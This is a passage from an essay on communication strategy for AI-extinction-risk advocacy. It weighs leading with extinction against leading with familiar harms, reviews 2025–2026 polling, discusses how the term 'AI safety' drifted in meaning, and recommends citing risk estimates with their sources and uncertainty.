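Part of the case for plain speech is the logical point that softer words can win support for a different goal. Suppose 10,000 people sign a petition to protect children from AI companions. The organisers can fairly tell a minister that 10,000 people want children protected, but they can't claim that those people want to stop the development of superintelligence. Most of the signers may be satisfied once the government introduces an age limit.

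The prediction about trust is harder to assess, because neither message test measured trust. Someone who joined to protect children might feel used if they learned that the organisers were mainly worried about extinction. A commenter on the forum post about familiar harms wrote that they would never join a movement focused only on extinction, because they think the arguments for it are wrong, but would join one about harms they can already see. A campaign about familiar harms could recruit this person, then lose them if it later turned to extinction. MIRI offers no evidence of how often that happens.

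But campaigners can start with familiar harms without concealing anything. The Engagious script mentions jobs first and catastrophe a few minutes later, so nobody who hears all of it could complain of a hidden agenda. A campaigner can also care about both. Campaigners risk losing trust if they leave out their main reason for campaigning, and the order in which they raise their concerns matters much less.

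The experience with the OpenAI incident raises doubts about one part of MIRI's strategy. In 2024, MIRI chose not to make demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, partly because it thought the worst abilities couldn't be shown until it was too late, though it welcomed other people's work on milder examples. The dial tests suggest that a milder example can make the larger warning much more believable.

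### Which case fits opinion in 2026?

The tendency to avoid thoughts of death hasn't kept people from worrying about extinction. YouGov recorded a rise in concern about existential risks between March and June 2025, although Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that November that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were at least somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same month, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

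The two sources that argue for emphasizing familiar harms disagree about the earlier trend. Trippenbach and colleagues say concern about losing control of AI held steady at around 60%, while the forum post says it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Both cite the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey. At least one is probably comparing answers to different questions.

Plain speech may have contributed to the growth in concern. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios. But the same news showed that blunt language doesn't guarantee trust. Weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and many people took it for a blunder or marketing. Audiences judge the speaker's motives as well as the words, so they may be more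 receptive to a campaigner with nothing to sell than to an executive.

Familiar harms still worry more people. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 79% were concerned about technology's effect on children's development and 83% about privacy, compared with 41% about a technology ending the human race. That survey covered all technology, but Quinnipiac's AI polls also found more concern about dangers that are easy to picture. In March 2026, seven in ten Americans told Quinnipiac they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In September, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so by themselves.

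Voters' belief that AI is dangerous also hasn't made it a priority for them. In the poll by The Argument, far more voters thought extinction from AI was likely than put AI among their top two issues. The poll was taken before September's alarm, so AI may have risen up the list since. This gap is still the strongest point in favour of Trippenbach and colleagues, whose main subject is how to make voters care enough to act.

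Leading with extinction might also appeal more to liberals. In YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending humanity has grown since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives. Trippenbach and colleagues regard children's safety as a concern both parties share, so a campaign that needs Republican votes has a reason to lead with that instead.

The right choice therefore depends partly on what the campaign wants. Most Americans already support independent safety standards, so a campaign for those standards mainly has to make the subject seem more urgent, and talking about familiar harms can help. A campaign for a worldwide shutdown has to change what people want. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News also found that most people wanted slower development, not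 an end to it. People who prefer a slowdown are unlikely to support a shutdown unless someone tells them why it might be necessary.

### What happened to "AI safety"

A campaigner who chooses a word carefully still can't control how other people use it. Many of the people who first organised under the name "AI safety" feared human extinction. Companies, universities and governments adopted the term and also applied it to offensive chatbots, biased software and other problems in existing products. Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that it had come to mean short-term work that was easy to publish and fund, and promoted a replacement, "AI notkilleveryoneism".

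"AI notkilleveryoneism," the proposed replacement for "AI safety," is hard to misunderstand, as intended, but few people use it. "AI safety" spread because it sounded reasonable to almost everyone, and it sounded reasonable partly because people could read their own concerns into it. Britain was willing to found an AI Safety Institute, but it is hard to imagine any government putting "notkilleveryoneism" in an institute's name.

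In *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville compared an abstract word to a box with a false bottom, because a speaker can put in whatever ideas he likes and take them out again unseen. A coalition that forms around such a word may discover only later that its members wanted different things. For example, two people could both support "safety standards" for AI in a poll, one to stop chatbots from insulting customers and the other to prevent an AI takeover.

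Whether "AI safety" has drifted from its proper meaning depends on who is judging. Engineers used "safety" for ordinary accidents long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a definition that includes all harm from AI, so people who study biased software can reasonably use the term for their work. But anyone who used it to mean preventing extinction now has to explain again what they mean.

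If a group abandons the name "AI safety" without agreeing on a replacement, other people will still need to call it something, and its opponents readily suggest "doomers". The meaning of a new name might also drift if the name became popular enough to attract money and prestige.

Precise terms can also change meaning, as "superintelligence" did when the federal government adopted it. The best protection is to spell out the meaning, for example by asking for a ban on "AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually everything", which is longer but much harder to misread.

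### Claims an audience can check

Some good habits don't depend on knowing which message persuades people best. A campaigner can name the outcome, give its probability and the source of that figure, and mention who disagrees. "Experts warn that AI could destroy us" does none of these. A better version would be:

In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%, and nearly half said 10% or more. Forecasters with good track records have given much lower figures.

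When a campaigner quotes an estimate of AI risk, naming the outcome prevents people from confusing extinction with a disaster that most of humanity would survive. Citing the source lets people check who answered and when. If the figure applies only to the next decade, or only if nobody regulates AI, the campaigner should say that too. If the estimate is one person's, the campaigner should name that person so that listeners don't mistake it for the view of a whole field.

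The best-known experiments on admitting uncertainty are fairly reassuring for campaigners who worry that it will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants saw facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the facts were. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of that fall came from vague verbal statements, while numerical ranges reduced trust very little.

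This supports giving a range rather than saying something like "nobody really knows". The result is less certain to apply to extinction risk. An official statistic might be wrong by a few per cent, whereas estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of a hundred, and people may react differently to uncertainty that large. They may also react differently to disagreement among experts, since even modest dissent lowered support for environmental policy in Aklin and Urpelainen's experiment.

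PauseAI's *Communication strategy* tells volunteers to emphasise uncertainty and show people expert surveys, which is good advice. It also recommends deferring to the three most-cited AI scientists because all of them warn about existential risk. Their warnings are a fair reason to take the danger seriously, but a listener who hears only those three names will get a false idea of how much experts agree.

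A campaign that mentions the other side may lose some immediate support, but its claim becomes safer for other people to repeat. If the campaign has already told a lawmaker that superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 1%, she won't feel misled when an opponent cites that figure in a debate.
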